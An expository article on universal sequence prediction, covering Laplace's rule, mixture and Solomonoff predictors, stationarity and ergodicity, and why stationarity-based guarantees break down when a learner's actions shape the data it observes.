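# Sequence prediction when predictions influence outcomes: stationarity, Markov assumptions and convergence guarantees for learners that act

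## What is sequence prediction, and what changes when the predictor acts?

Sequence prediction is the task of forecasting the next item in a series of observations from the items before it. The items may be letters in a text, bases in a strand of DNA, daily share prices, or wet and dry days in one town. Bondaschi and Gastpar (2026), in *Batch Universal Prediction via Conditional Additive Smoothing*, trace the subject back at least to Laplace and connect it to today's language models, which learn by predicting the next token of a text.

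Much of the theory concerns universal predictors. A universal predictor is a single rule whose forecasts become accurate for every source of data in some very large class, so the forecaster need not know which source produces the data. Most of this theory assumes that the forecasts do not affect the data. That assumption is reasonable for weather forecasting but wrong for a chess player, whose next position depends on the last move, and for a doctor, whose patient's condition depends on the treatment.

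### Sources, predictors and loss

A sequence is an endless string x₁x₂x₃… of symbols from a finite alphabet, such as 0 for a wet day and 1 for a dry one. The source is whatever produces the string, and the theory represents it by a probability measure μ on infinite sequences. The measure is specified by giving, for every finite string x₁…xₙ, the probability μ(x₁…xₙ) that the sequence begins with it. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, states the two conditions these probabilities must meet: the empty string has probability 1, and μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x) for every string x, because the next symbol must be either 0 or 1. Dividing μ(x₁…xₙ₊₁) by μ(x₁…xₙ) gives the probability of the next symbol given the past. The definition doesn't require the days to be independent or the odds to stay the same from year to year. It also covers deterministic sequences, where the source puts all its probability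 on one string.

A predictor is a rule that takes the string so far and returns probabilities for the next symbol. Multiplying its successive predictions along a string gives a probability for the whole string, so a predictor also defines a measure on infinite sequences. The monograph *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (Ryabko, 2019) is based on the observation that a predictor and the process it forecasts are the same kind of mathematical object.

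The usual score for a predictor is log loss. If the predictor gave probability p to the symbol that then occurred, its loss is −log p. With base-2 logarithms, loss is measured in bits, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit, 1/4 gives two, and 1 gives zero. The loss is infinite if the predictor gave probability zero to the symbol that occurred. Since logarithms turn products into sums, the total loss over a string is −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to the whole string. No predictor has a lower expected loss than one that uses the source's own probabilities, so the natural measure of error is the excess over that minimum.

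### Laplace's rule

Laplace asked how probable it is that the sun will rise tomorrow, given that it has risen every day for five thousand years. He treated the days as independent trials with one fixed but unknown chance of success. If k of the first n trials succeeded, his rule gives the next trial a (k+1)/(n+2) probability of success. Five thousand years is about 1.83 million days, so the rule gives a chance of roughly one in 1.83 million that the sun will not rise tomorrow.

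A short run of data shows the rule at work. Suppose the first four days are dry, dry, wet, dry.

| Data so far | Probability of a 1 | What came | Probability it had | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.58 |
| 11 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 2.00 |
| 110 | 3/5 | 1 | 3/5 | 0.74 |

The total loss is 4.32 bits, which matches the product of the fourth column, 1/20. A forecaster who said 1/2 every day would have lost 4 bits, and one who knew that the chance of a dry day was 3/4 would have lost about 3.25. Four days are too few for the rule to make up for the loss it incurs while learning. But the added 1 and 2 keep its loss finite. A forecaster who used the raw frequency k/n would have given a dry third day probability 1 after two dry days, and would have suffered an infinite loss when that day was wet.

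For every source of independent trials with a fixed chance, the probabilities given by Laplace's rule converge to the true one with probability 1. The related Krichevsky–Trofimov rule adds 1/2 to each count where Laplace adds 1. Bondaschi and Gastpar note that for such sources, its worst-case excess loss over a forecaster who knows the true chance is within a constant of the smallest that any predictor can achieve. But both results assume independent trials. As Ryabko remarks, sunrises on different days are plainly not independent, and when a model's assumptions fail, its guarantee implies nothing about the quality of the forecasts.

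### Mixture predictors

A forecaster who does not want to stake everything on one model can average many of them. A mixture predictor over models μ₁, μ₂, … gives each string the probability

ρ(x₁…xₙ) = w₁ μ₁(x₁…xₙ) + w₂ μ₂(x₁…xₙ) + …

where the weights w₁, w₂, … are positive and add up to 1. Its forecast for the next symbol is the weighted average of the models' forecasts, and after each symbol Bayes' rule adjusts the weights:

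new wₖ = old wₖ × (probability model k gave the symbol) ÷ (probability the mixture gave it)

Suppose model A gives a dry day probability 0.5, model B gives it 0.8, and each starts with weight 0.5. The mixture's first forecast is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65. If the day is dry, model A's weight falls to 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.65 ≈ 0.385 and model B's rises to 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.65 ≈ 0.615, so the next forecast is about 0.685. Laplace's rule is also a mixture of this kind. Its initial weight is spread evenly over every fixed probability between 0 and 1, so an integral replaces the sum.

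Much of the interest in mixtures comes from a simple bound on their loss. Every term in the sum is non-negative, so ρ(x₁…xₙ) is at least wₖ μₖ(x₁…xₙ). Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's total loss exceeds that of model k by at most −log₂ wₖ. In the example, this is one bit, regardless of the sequence's length or source.

A stronger result holds when the true source is among the models. Sterkenburg uses a 1962 theorem of Blackwell and Dubins to show that, for any countable list of sources, the mixture's forecasts converge with probability 1 to the true conditional probabilities of whichever listed source generates the data. The proof requires only that every event with positive probability under a listed source also has positive probability under the mixture, which the positive weights guarantee. The sources may be nonstationary, with statistics that drift over time, and may have unlimited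 memory. The list can include every computable probability measure, but the mixture is then not computable.

Some list is still necessary, however, because no predictor does well on every sequence. Given any predictor on a binary alphabet, one can construct a sequence by choosing, at each step, the symbol to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. The predictor's log loss on that sequence is at least one bit at every step, which is no better than assigning each symbol probability 1/2. A "universal" predictor is therefore universal only for some class.

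### When the learner acts

Ryabko points out that work on sequence prediction usually relies on the unstated assumption that the environment is passive, meaning that predictions do not affect future outcomes. Without this assumption, the notation must also represent what the learner does.

At each step t the learner takes an action aₜ from a finite set. It then receives an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ, a number that scores how well things are going. Write eₜ for the observation and reward together, and hₜ for the history a₁e₁…aₜeₜ. A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each next action from the history so far. An environment ν gives the probability of each next eₜ from the history and the action just taken, and this conditional law is the environment's kernel. Both may depend on the entire past. Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments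 with Arbitrary Dependence*, write the probability of a history as an alternating product, and recent work still uses the same form:

P(hₜ) = π(a₁) ν(e₁ | a₁) × π(a₂ | h₁) ν(e₂ | h₁a₂) × … × π(aₜ | hₜ₋₁) ν(eₜ | hₜ₋₁aₜ)

Suppose a doctor treats a patient on the first day with probability 0.5 and, if the patient improves, treats again the next day with probability 0.9. A treated patient improves on the first day with probability 0.7 and, if treated again after improving, improves on the second day with probability 0.8. The history "treat, better, treat, better" then has probability 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.252. The doctor's choices contribute a factor of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the patient's responses contribute a factor of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

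If the doctor's policy is fixed, this product is a probability measure on strings of actions and observations. It is therefore a source, and the convergence theorem for mixtures can apply to it. A different policy gives a different source, even for the same patient, and without a policy the probability of a history is undefined.

In a passive environment, the learner's past and present actions do not affect the probabilities of the observations. The reward may still depend on the action, as when a forecaster earns a bonus for accuracy. In an active environment, the learner's actions or forecasts can affect future observations. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, classes the choice between an umbrella and sunglasses as passive because it does not change the weather (ignoring butterfly effects). Playing chess and treating a patient are active cases, since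 one mistake may lose the game and the wrong treatment may kill the patient. Hutter calls the analysis of active settings "immensely more involved".

A forecast can be an action, just as a chess move or a medical treatment is. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, imagined a sound bank in 1932 that collapses because enough depositors believe a rumour that it is insolvent. He contrasted this with Halley's comet, whose orbit no prediction disturbs. If the rumour were replaced by the bank's own published forecast of whether it will survive, the probability of failure would depend on the forecast, even if the bank did nothing else. A forecast of near-certain failure could start the run that makes it accurate, while a calm forecast might have been accurate as well. Less dramatic cases are common. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, mentions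 economic forecasts that move market prices and election forecasts that change turnout. In the product formula, the forecast takes the place of the action aₜ.

### Two difficulties of active learning

Ryabko calls problems of this kind "active learning", meaning learning while acting on the source of the data. Elsewhere in machine learning, the term often refers to choosing which examples a human should label. The main instances in Ryabko's sense are reinforcement learning, in which a learner tries to collect reward from an environment that responds to it, and the bandit problem, in which the learner repeatedly picks one of several sources of reward, like a gambler choosing among slot machines.

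Ryabko identifies two difficulties that prediction alone does not have. One is that some actions are fatal, meaning that the learner cannot recover from them. A weather forecaster who is badly wrong on Monday can start afresh on Tuesday with one more day of data, but a doctor who learns that a drug is lethal by giving it to a patient cannot use that knowledge to save the patient. The literature calls such situations traps, and Ryabko and Hutter equate the difficulty of active learning with them, at least when the set of candidate environments is countable.

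The other difficulty is that the learner sees an outcome only for the action it took. Bandit problems isolate this difficulty, because pulling one lever doesn't affect later outcomes from the others. Suppose a doctor uses a mixture of two models with equal weights. Both give an untreated patient a 0.5 probability of improving, but for a treated patient one gives 0.7 and the other 0.2. If the doctor never treats anyone, the models assign the same probability to every observed outcome, so their weights stay equal even after years of exactly correct probabilities for untreated patients. A single treated patient who improved would raise the first model's weight from 0.5 to about 0.78.

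*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) states that training on log loss does not constrain a predictor's outputs at combinations of history and action that never occur in training. Exploration means choosing actions partly for what they reveal, rather than only for the reward they bring. The first difficulty makes exploration risky, because an untried action may be informative but also irreversible.

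Reinforcement learning and bandit theory usually make more restrictive assumptions than universal prediction does. Reinforcement learning typically makes a Markov assumption, under which a limited summary of the past determines the probabilities of what comes next. Bandit theory typically assumes independent outcomes with fixed probabilities. Ryabko sees no reason to expect results about mixtures to carry over directly to the general problem, and suggests treating prediction as one building block, alongside exploration and statistical testing.

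It is still unsettled how much of the passive theory holds without such assumptions. In 2009 Hutter judged most of the key questions about universal sequence prediction solved and many of those about universal agents open, with convergence results for agents "much weaker than in the passive case". There has been progress since. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, stress that Bayesian predictions converge without Markov or stationarity assumptions if the learner's models include the true joint behaviour of itself and its surroundings, a condition known as a grain of truth. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, prove that under a related condition, a learner that keeps exploring at random eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best future reward still attainable. This comparison leaves out opportunities that the learner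 has already destroyed.

A predictor that only observes can be guaranteed to converge if the true source is on a countable list of candidates. What guarantee can replace this one when the learner's actions influence the sequence?

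## What does stationarity give a predictor that only watches?

A forecaster who cannot list the candidate sources must make some other assumption about the data, usually stationarity, which means that the probability of a pattern does not depend on when it occurs. This allows for far more than Laplace's independent trials, because a stationary source may have unlimited memory. The assumption is still strong enough for one predictor to succeed on every stationary source, though only on average over time.

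### Stationary and ergodic processes

A process μ is stationary if every string has the same probability at every position. That is, for every string a₁…aₙ and every shift k,

μ(x₁…xₙ = a₁…aₙ) = μ(x₁₊ₖ…xₙ₊ₖ = a₁…aₙ)

Suppose that in a town a dry day follows a dry day with probability 0.8 and follows a wet day with probability 0.4. If the first day is dry with probability 2/3, the second is dry with probability 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4 = 2/3, and so is every later day. The process is stationary even though each day depends on the one before. If the town's climate were slowly drying out, the process would be nonstationary.

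A stationary process is ergodic if, with probability 1, the frequency of every string in one long run converges to the probability of that string. *Predicting the outcomes of every process…* (Ryabko and Ryabko, 2015) uses this definition, which is equivalent to the textbook one, in which every set of sequences that is unchanged by a shift in time has probability 0 or 1. The weather process is ergodic, and in almost every long run two thirds of the days are dry. Another process outputs 010101… or 101010…, each with probability 1/2. The first symbol determines all the others, but the process is still ergodic because the frequencies in either run match the probabilities.

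A stationary process need not be ergodic. Suppose someone picks one of two biased coins at random and tosses it forever. One coin lands heads with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.8. The process is stationary because the probability of any sequence of results is the same whenever the sequence starts. In particular, the probability of heads is 0.5 on every toss. But the process is not ergodic, because the frequency of heads in a single run settles at 0.2 or 0.8 instead of 0.5. A forecaster sees only one run and needs the probabilities of the coin that produced it. Györfi, Morvai and Yakowitz (1998), in *Limits to consistent on-line forecasting for ergodic time series*, point out that nonergodic stationary processes are mixtures of ergodic ones, like this one, and conclude that ergodicity is not vital for prediction.

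### Why the past is informative

The natural way to estimate the probability that the next symbol is a 1, given the last k symbols, is to find every earlier occurrence of those k symbols and take the fraction that were followed by a 1. For an ergodic process, the number of occurrences and the number followed by a 1, each divided by the length of the data, converge to the corresponding probabilities, so the estimate converges too. A finite alphabet has finitely many windows of length k, so the estimate converges for all of them. Hanneke (2017), in *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, attributes learning theory's reliance on such assumptions to these laws of large numbers, and stresses that the assumptions are sufficient for learning but not necessary.

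The source may of course depend on more than the last k symbols. The conditional entropy hₖ measures how much a short window costs:

hₖ = the expected value of −log₂ μ(xₖ₊₁ | x₁…xₖ)

The quantity hₖ is the expected loss, in bits, of a forecaster who knows the source but looks only at the last k symbols. Because the source is stationary, hₖ is the same at every date. A longer window cannot increase the loss, so hₖ falls or stays level as k grows, and it approaches a limit h∞ called the entropy rate. For the weather process, h₀ is about 0.918 bits and h₁ about 0.805. Windows longer than one day do not reduce the loss further, because this is a Markov process of order 1, meaning that the last symbol alone determines the probabilities of the next.

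A predictor that uses the source's true probabilities has an expected loss of h₀ + h₁ + … + hₙ₋₁ on the first n symbols, and its average per symbol tends to h∞. No predictor can achieve a lower long-run average expected loss. A Markov model of order k, with the right probabilities, comes within hₖ − h∞ of that minimum. This gap shrinks to zero as k grows, so Markov models of growing order can approximate any stationary source in expected loss, even one with unlimited memory.

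### A mixture over all Markov orders

A forecaster doesn't know which k to use. A small k ignores useful history, while a large one splits the data among so many windows that most counts are tiny. *Applications of Universal Source Coding to Statistical Analysis of Time Series* (Boris Ryabko, 2008) describes a predictor from 1988 that averages over every order k.

The components are order-k predictors K₀, K₁, K₂ and so on. Each Kₖ keeps separate counts for each window of length k and applies the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule to them. Take the string 00101100111010 and k = 2. The string ends in 10, and the symbols that followed earlier occurrences of 10 were 1, 0 and 1. The order-2 predictor therefore gives a 1 the probability (2 + 1/2)/(3 + 1) = 0.625. The mixture is

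R(x₁…xₜ) = ω₁ K₀(x₁…xₜ) + ω₂ K₁(x₁…xₜ) + ω₃ K₂(x₁…xₜ) + …

Boris Ryabko's weights begin with ω₁ ≈ 0.369 and ω₂ ≈ 0.131, but any positive weights that add up to 1 would do.

In the first 21 symbols of 010101…, for example, 0s and 1s are about equally common, so K₀ learns nothing useful and its total loss is 23.5 bits. K₁ soon learns that 1 follows 0 and 0 follows 1, and its total loss is 6.0 bits. The mixture loses at most log₂(1/0.131) ≈ 2.9 bits more than K₁, which keeps its total below 9 bits without the forecaster having to be given the right order in advance.

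The proof for stationary sources in general has the same structure. For a binary source, the expected total loss of Kₖ on t symbols is at most

t hₖ + ½ × 2ᵏ log₂ t + C

where C does not depend on t. The middle term is the cost of estimating 2ᵏ unknown probabilities, at about ½ log₂ t bits each. The mixture adds at most log₂(1/ωₖ₊₁) bits. Dividing by t gives

average expected loss of R ≤ hₖ + (2ᵏ log₂ t)/(2t) + (C + log₂(1/ωₖ₊₁))/t

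For fixed k, the last two terms vanish as t grows, so the long-run average loss is at most hₖ. This holds for every k, and hₖ gets arbitrarily close to h∞, so the long-run average loss is at most h∞. No predictor can do better, so it equals h∞.

For ergodic sources, the same limit holds with probability 1 along a single run, as well as in expectation. *Bounds for Algorithmic Mutual Information and a Unifilar Order Estimator* (Dębowski, 2020) gives a compact proof. It requires that the mixture include Markov chains of every order and that, for each fixed order, the extra loss from learning the parameters grow more slowly than the amount of data.

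This result about loss also constrains the forecasts. By Pinsker's inequality, the excess loss at each date bounds the squared distance between the forecast and the true conditional probabilities. Boris Ryabko shows that the average distance over time therefore tends to zero in expectation. Some forecasts may still be badly wrong, but their share of the total tends to zero.

### Lempel–Ziv parsing

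Data compression leads to a predictor with a similar guarantee and much simpler bookkeeping. The LZ78 algorithm, which Lempel and Ziv published in 1978, cuts a sequence into phrases, each of which is the shortest string that has not yet appeared as a phrase. It cuts the string used above as follows:

0 | 01 | 011 | 00 | 1 | 11 | 010

Every phrase is an earlier phrase plus one new symbol (or a single symbol, if no earlier phrase fits), so a compressor can store it as a pointer and a symbol.

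Sagan and Weissman (2024), in *A Family of LZ78-based Universal Sequential Probability Assignments*, turn this parsing into a family of predictors. The context for the next symbol is the part of the current phrase that has already appeared. The predictor counts which symbols followed that context in earlier phrases and adds a small constant to each count. In the example, a new phrase is about to begin, so the context is empty. Five of the seven phrases start with 0, so with 1/2 added to each count, a 0 gets probability 5.5/8 ≈ 0.69. If the next symbol is 0, the context becomes "0". Four earlier phrases continued past an initial 0, three of them with a 1, so a 1 then gets probability 3.5/5 = 0.7.

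The number of phrases in n symbols is at most of order n/log n, so phrases and contexts keep getting longer without anyone choosing a window length. Sagan and Weissman prove that on every individual sequence, with no assumption about its source, the Lempel–Ziv predictor's long-run average log loss is no higher than that of any predictor with finitely many internal states. These include order-k Markov predictors, so on a stationary ergodic source the Lempel–Ziv predictor's average loss is at most hₖ for every k, and therefore again falls to h∞. A learner that has to choose actions can use the same parsing, but the analysis is harder.

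### No convergence at every step, and no rate

A predictor can keep making large errors forever even when its average error is small. Györfi and colleagues prove that for every predictor there is a stationary ergodic binary process on which, with probability at least 1/8, the forecast differs from the true conditional probability by at least 1/4 infinitely often. They credit the result to Bailey's unpublished 1976 thesis and Boris Ryabko's 1988 paper, and they simplify Ryabko's argument.

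The construction uses a hidden chain of states 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. From state 0 the chain always moves to 1 and then to 2. From state 2 onwards it either advances by one or returns to 0, each with probability 1/2. The forecaster sees a symbol instead of the state. The symbol is 0 in states 0 and 1, and 1 in states 2, 4, 6 and so on. The symbols for states 3, 5, 7 and so on are not yet fixed.

Suppose the chain starts in state 0, which happens with probability 1/4, and has just reached state 4 for the first time. The predictor can work out the current state from the symbols so far. If the chain now returns to state 0, the next symbol is a 0. If it advances, the next symbol is whatever state 5 shows. So the true probability of a 1 is 0 if state 5 shows a 0, and 1/2 if it shows a 1. The predictor cannot tell which from the data, because the chain has never visited state 5. The designer of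 the process can therefore choose state 5's symbol after inspecting the predictor's rule. If the rule is more likely than not to give a 1 a probability of at least 1/4 here, the designer assigns a 0 to state 5, and otherwise a 1. Either way, the forecast is off by at least 1/4 with probability at least 1/8. The designer then does the same for state 7, state 9 and every later odd state.

The environment is passive because the designer fixes all the symbols before the data begin. The predictor fails because a stationary process can keep producing new situations, though it does so more and more rarely. The time-averaged guarantee still holds because the chain spends only a fraction 1/4ᵏ of its time in state 2k. Györfi and colleagues also note that some predictors converge in probability, meaning that the chance of a large error at date n tends to zero as n grows. If the source is Markov of some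 finite order, even an unknown one, Boris Ryabko's mixture converges at every step with probability 1, because such a source eventually stops producing new windows.

The average error also has no general convergence rate. For a binary source of known order k, the excess loss per symbol after t symbols is about 2ᵏ log₂ t/(2t). With k = 10 and a million symbols, this is about 0.01 bits. With k = 20, there are more possible windows than symbols, and the bound of about 10 bits per symbol is useless because always giving each symbol probability 1/2 has a loss of only one bit. In the proof above, the order k needed to bring hₖ close to h∞ depends on the source and can be arbitrarily large, so the proof doesn't limit how long convergence can take.

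No method can guarantee a rate of convergence that holds for every stationary ergodic source. Shields proved in 1993 that, for any function r(n) that grows more slowly than n, no single predictor can keep its total expected excess loss below a constant times r(n) on every such source, even if the constant may differ from source to source. *Coding on countably infinite alphabets* (Boucheron, Garivier and Gassiat, 2008) reports this theorem. Dębowski (2015), in *Regular Hilberg Processes*, constructed stationary processes on which the expected length of any uniquely decodable code is orders of magnitude greater than the entropy of the ergodic component that generates the data. Code length is equivalent to log loss, so a forecaster who does not know the component has many times the loss of one who does. Stationarity thus ensures that the average error eventually becomes small, but sets no bound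 on how much data that takes.

The finite alphabet also matters. Boucheron and colleagues note that if the symbols can be any positive whole number, no single predictor has an average excess loss that goes to zero on every source, even if only sources of independent trials are considered.

### When the source is not stationary but a stationary model works

Few people believe that share prices or written texts are exactly stationary, but a stationary model may still forecast them well enough. Ryabko and Ryabko formalized this possibility as the class of processes for which at least one stationary ergodic predictor has vanishing average error, and proved that no single predictor succeeds on every process in the class.

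The proof shows that this class of processes is much larger than it looks, because it contains every deterministic sequence. Take any sequence x₁x₂x₃… and a chain with states 1, 2, 3 and so on. From state j the chain advances to j + 1 with probability j²/(j+1)², and otherwise returns to state 1. Let it output the symbol xⱼ whenever it is in state j. Starting from state 1, the probability of advancing n times in a row is

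(1/4) × (4/9) × … × n²/(n+1)² = 1/(n+1)²

Long runs are thus fairly likely, but the chain still returns to state 1 often enough to have a stationary version. In that version, the first n symbols are x₁…xₙ with probability at least a constant divided by (n+1)². Its total loss in predicting x₁…xₙ is therefore at most 2 log₂(n+1) bits plus a constant, which is less than 41 bits for a million symbols. Because this bound grows only logarithmically, the average loss per symbol tends to zero.

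So every deterministic sequence has its own successful stationary predictor. But no single predictor works for the whole class, because for any predictor, the construction with the less likely symbol gives a sequence on which it loses at least one bit at every step.

The stationary predictor in this proof succeeds only because its infinitely many parameters already contain the entire sequence, which is not what practitioners mean by a good stationary model. For finite memory, however, Ryabko and Ryabko cite an earlier result that one predictor works for every process that some finite-memory predictor can predict. They add that this result extends to hidden Markov models with finitely many states, in which the observer sees only a function of the chain's state. It does not extend to models with countably many states, because the chain in the proof is one of these.

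### A bound that does not need stationarity

The other route to a guarantee starts from a list of candidates. Let ρ be a mixture over a countable list of sources, let μ be the true source, and suppose μ is on the list with prior weight w. By the earlier bound on mixtures, the total loss of ρ on any string exceeds that of μ by at most log₂(1/w) bits. Averaging this difference over the strings that μ produces gives

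Dₙ = the expected value of log₂ [μ(x₁…xₙ)/ρ(x₁…xₙ)] ≤ log₂(1/w)

Dₙ, the mixture's total expected loss minus that of the true source, is the sum d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ, where dₜ is the expected excess loss at date t. No dₜ is negative, because no forecast has a lower expected loss than the true conditional probabilities. Since the bound log₂(1/w) on Dₙ does not grow with n, the infinite sum is also at most log₂(1/w), so dₜ must tend to zero.

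If the true source has prior weight 1/1000, the total expected excess loss over all time is less than 10 bits. For binary data, Pinsker's inequality then implies that the expected number of forecasts that miss the true probability by 0.1 or more is at most 345, however long the sequence runs. Like the convergence theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, these bounds do not require the source to be stationary or ergodic, or to have finite memory. The bounds still hold when the data depend on a learner's actions, but they guarantee less.

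This is convergence at every step, which Györfi and colleagues proved impossible for the class of all stationary ergodic sources. The two results are compatible because that class is uncountable. In their construction, every infinite sequence of choices for the odd-numbered states gives a different process, so any countable list leaves out most of these processes.

### Solomonoff's mixture

The broadest list contains every source whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor of this kind in 1964. In Hutter's version, each source ν has the weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, so simpler sources start with more weight. (For technical reasons, the list also includes some objects whose probabilities add up to less than 1.) Equivalently, Solomonoff's probability for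 a string is the chance that a universal computer running a program of random coin flips produces output that begins with that string.

With these weights, log₂(1/w) is K(μ). If a 1,000-bit program describes the true source, the total expected excess loss is at most 1,000 bits, and on binary data the expected number of forecasts that miss the true probability by 0.1 or more is at most about 35,000. Switching programming languages would change these figures somewhat, but it changes K only by an additive constant.

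One drawback, as noted, is that this predictor is incomputable. If a program could compute it, a slightly longer program could run it and output, at each step, the symbol given the lower probability. The resulting sequence would come from a computable source, yet the predictor would lose at least one bit on it at every step, contradicting the bound. The same argument applies to any predictor that succeeds on all computable sources. Practical work has to rely on approximations, and Hutter mentions Lempel–Ziv compression as one way to approximate K.

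The guarantee also requires the true source to be on the list. Daniil Ryabko's monograph on mixture predictors gives a simple example of what can happen otherwise. Let the k-th source on a list output k zeros followed by ones forever, and let the actual data be all zeros. No listed source produces this data, but some match it for any finite length. With weights proportional to 1/k², the mixture's total loss on n zeros grows only like log₂ n, so its average loss vanishes. With weights 2⁻ᵏ, the total is n − 1 bits, about as bad as guessing. The choice of weights affects only the size of a constant when the true source is on the list, but here it determines whether the forecaster learns anything. Solomonoff's list is long enough to make such omissions less likely, but it is also countable, so it cannot include every possible source. Daniil Ryabko remarks that predicting every computable source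 is the ultimate goal only for someone who accepts that all the probabilities in the world are computable.

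## Why does stationarity fail when actions change the data?

The guarantees for stationary sources depend on counting how often each symbol has followed a given pattern. When the learner acts, its choices help determine these frequencies, which can therefore drift even if the environment stays the same.

### Two meanings of "stationary"

Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, point out that the word has two meanings. In the study of time series, it describes a process whose joint probabilities stay the same under a shift in time. In reinforcement learning, it describes an environment that is fixed, so that a given policy always has the same expected performance. *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) writes the second meaning as an equation:

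sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, aₜ, εₜ)

Here sₜ is the state, a summary of the situation at time t, aₜ is the action, and εₜ is fresh random noise. The function F is the same at every step. This is a condition on the kernel, which is the conditional distribution of what comes next given the past and the latest action. A kernel that meets this condition is called time-invariant.

If the expected reward also depends only on the current state and action, some fixed policy does at least as well as any policy that uses the whole history. Reinforcement learning aims to find such a policy, so it can often do without stationary data, but the learner's own policy changes during the search.

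The data can be non-stationary even when the kernel is time-invariant. Stationarity in the first sense is a property of the probabilities of histories, which are undefined without a policy. Ryabko (2013), in *Unsupervised model-free representation learning*, notes that once the learner takes actions, the observations may no longer be stationary. Even the amount of information that past observations carry about the next one then depends on how the learner chooses its actions.

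### A frequency that rises from 0.55 to 0.9

Suppose the next bit is 1 with probability 0.9 after action 1 and with probability 0.2 after action 0, whatever happened earlier. If the learner takes action 1 with probability p, the probability of a 1 is

0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.7p

A learner that wants 1s might begin by choosing evenly, in which case 55% of the bits are 1s. As it comes to favour action 1, the frequency rises. It is 0.76 when p = 0.8, and 0.9 once the learner always takes action 1. The kernel consists of the same two numbers throughout. (If the action were a published forecast to which people respond, the frequencies could shift in the same way.)

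Suppose the learner chooses evenly for 1,000 steps and then always takes action 1. Laplace's rule, applied to the bits while ignoring the actions, gives a 1 a probability of about 0.55 at step 1,000. At step 2,000 it gives about (550 + 900)/2,000 = 0.725, but the true probability is then 0.9. At that step, the error adds about 0.13 bits to the expected log loss. The gap between the two probabilities shrinks only as 350/n, where n is the step number, so at step 10,000 the forecast is still 0.035 too low.

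Someone who plotted the bits would probably conclude that the source had changed at step 1,000. A predictor that discards old data would soon forecast 0.9. But if the learner then tried action 0 again, the probability of a 1 would immediately fall to 0.2, and a forecast of 0.9 would add almost two bits of avoidable loss. A longer window of past bits doesn't help while the learner chooses evenly between the actions, because the bits are then independent of one another. In this phase, a forecaster who sees only the bits loses at least 0.99 bits per step, whereas one who also knows the last action and the two probabilities loses 0.60.

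The forecaster can fix this case by conditioning on the last action, keeping a separate count for each action. In the first 1,000 steps, about 450 of the 500 uses of action 1 and about 100 of the 500 uses of action 0 produce a 1. Laplace's rule then gives a probability of 451/502 ≈ 0.898 for a 1 after action 1 and 101/502 ≈ 0.201 after action 0.

These estimates remain valid when the learner changes its policy. The outcomes of successive uses of action 1 are independent trials with a 0.9 chance of success, however the learner decides when to use it, as long as it decides before seeing the outcome. If the kernel depended on the last K steps, separate counts for each window of K steps would give equally valid estimates. But once the learner stops using action 0, it collects no more data on that action, and any error in the estimate remains.

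### A first action with permanent effects

Now suppose only the first action affects the odds. Every bit is 1 with probability 0.9 if that action is 1, and with probability 0.2 if it is 0. Conditioning on the last action doesn't help, and after K steps, the last K steps no longer include the first action. The kernel is still time-invariant in the sense of the equation above, because the state can record the first action and F can copy that record forward.

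If the learner picks its first action by tossing a fair coin, the bits behave like those in the earlier example of two biased coins, which is stationary but not ergodic. The lack of ergodicity does a forecaster little harm, since Laplace's rule still converges to the correct probability, 0.9 or 0.2.

But here the learner chose the coin, and to find out whether it chose well, it needs to know the odds for the other coin. Suppose it took action 1 and now sees 1s 90% of the time. Action 0 might have led to 1s 20% of the time, or 99% of the time. Both possibilities give every observation in this run the same probability, so no amount of further data can distinguish them, even though the learner's forecasts are as good as they can be.

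A second run could reveal the other branch. According to Chandak and colleagues, conventional methods for estimating how well a new policy would perform assume either that the learner can restart or that its interactions come from an ergodic steady state. Neither assumption holds for public health, which has a single long history that nobody can sample again. The recoverability condition, which requires that early mistakes not be permanent, excludes environments like the one above.

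### Stationarity under every fixed policy

It may be enough to require the environment to produce a stationary process under every fixed-window policy, which is a policy that never changes and depends only on the last K steps. (The literature calls these stationary policies.) Ryabko uses a condition of this type for policies that depend only on the current state. He calls an environment admissible if each such policy has exactly one stationary distribution, which is a set of state probabilities that stays the same from one step to the next.

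The first-action environment is not admissible because it has two states where the learner cannot leave either one after entering it, so any division of the probability between them stays the same. The environment with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2 is admissible if the state is the last bit, because either bit can follow either bit under every policy.

However, a learner does not follow a fixed-window policy, since its choices depend on everything it has seen. Suppose that in this admissible environment, the learner alternates between choosing evenly between the actions, to keep checking on action 0, and always taking action 1, with each phase twice as long as the one before. At the end of a phase of action 1, the learner has spent about two thirds of its time in such phases, and the overall frequency of 1s is about 0.78. At the end of a phase of choosing evenly, it is about 0.67. The learner's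 data therefore have no limiting frequency, although either policy alone would produce independent trials with a fixed chance of a 1, which is the simplest kind of stationary process.

Data that depend on a learner's actions can still satisfy a weaker form of stationarity. *Asymptotic nonparametric statistical analysis of stationary time series* (2019), another book by Ryabko, discusses asymptotically mean stationary processes, whose probabilities may drift but whose long-run averages converge. A single run can be enough to estimate these averages, but in general not the probabilities for the early part of the sequence. The learner that switched to action 1 for good after 1,000 steps produces an asymptotically mean stationary process, but the long-run averages describe only the policy on which it settled.

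A fixed-window policy can also make the data non-ergodic if its window includes the learner's own actions. For example, a learner that always repeats its last action keeps taking whichever action it took first. In the environment with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2, where no action has a lasting effect, this policy reproduces the process with two biased coins. Whether the data are ergodic therefore depends on the policy as well as the environment.

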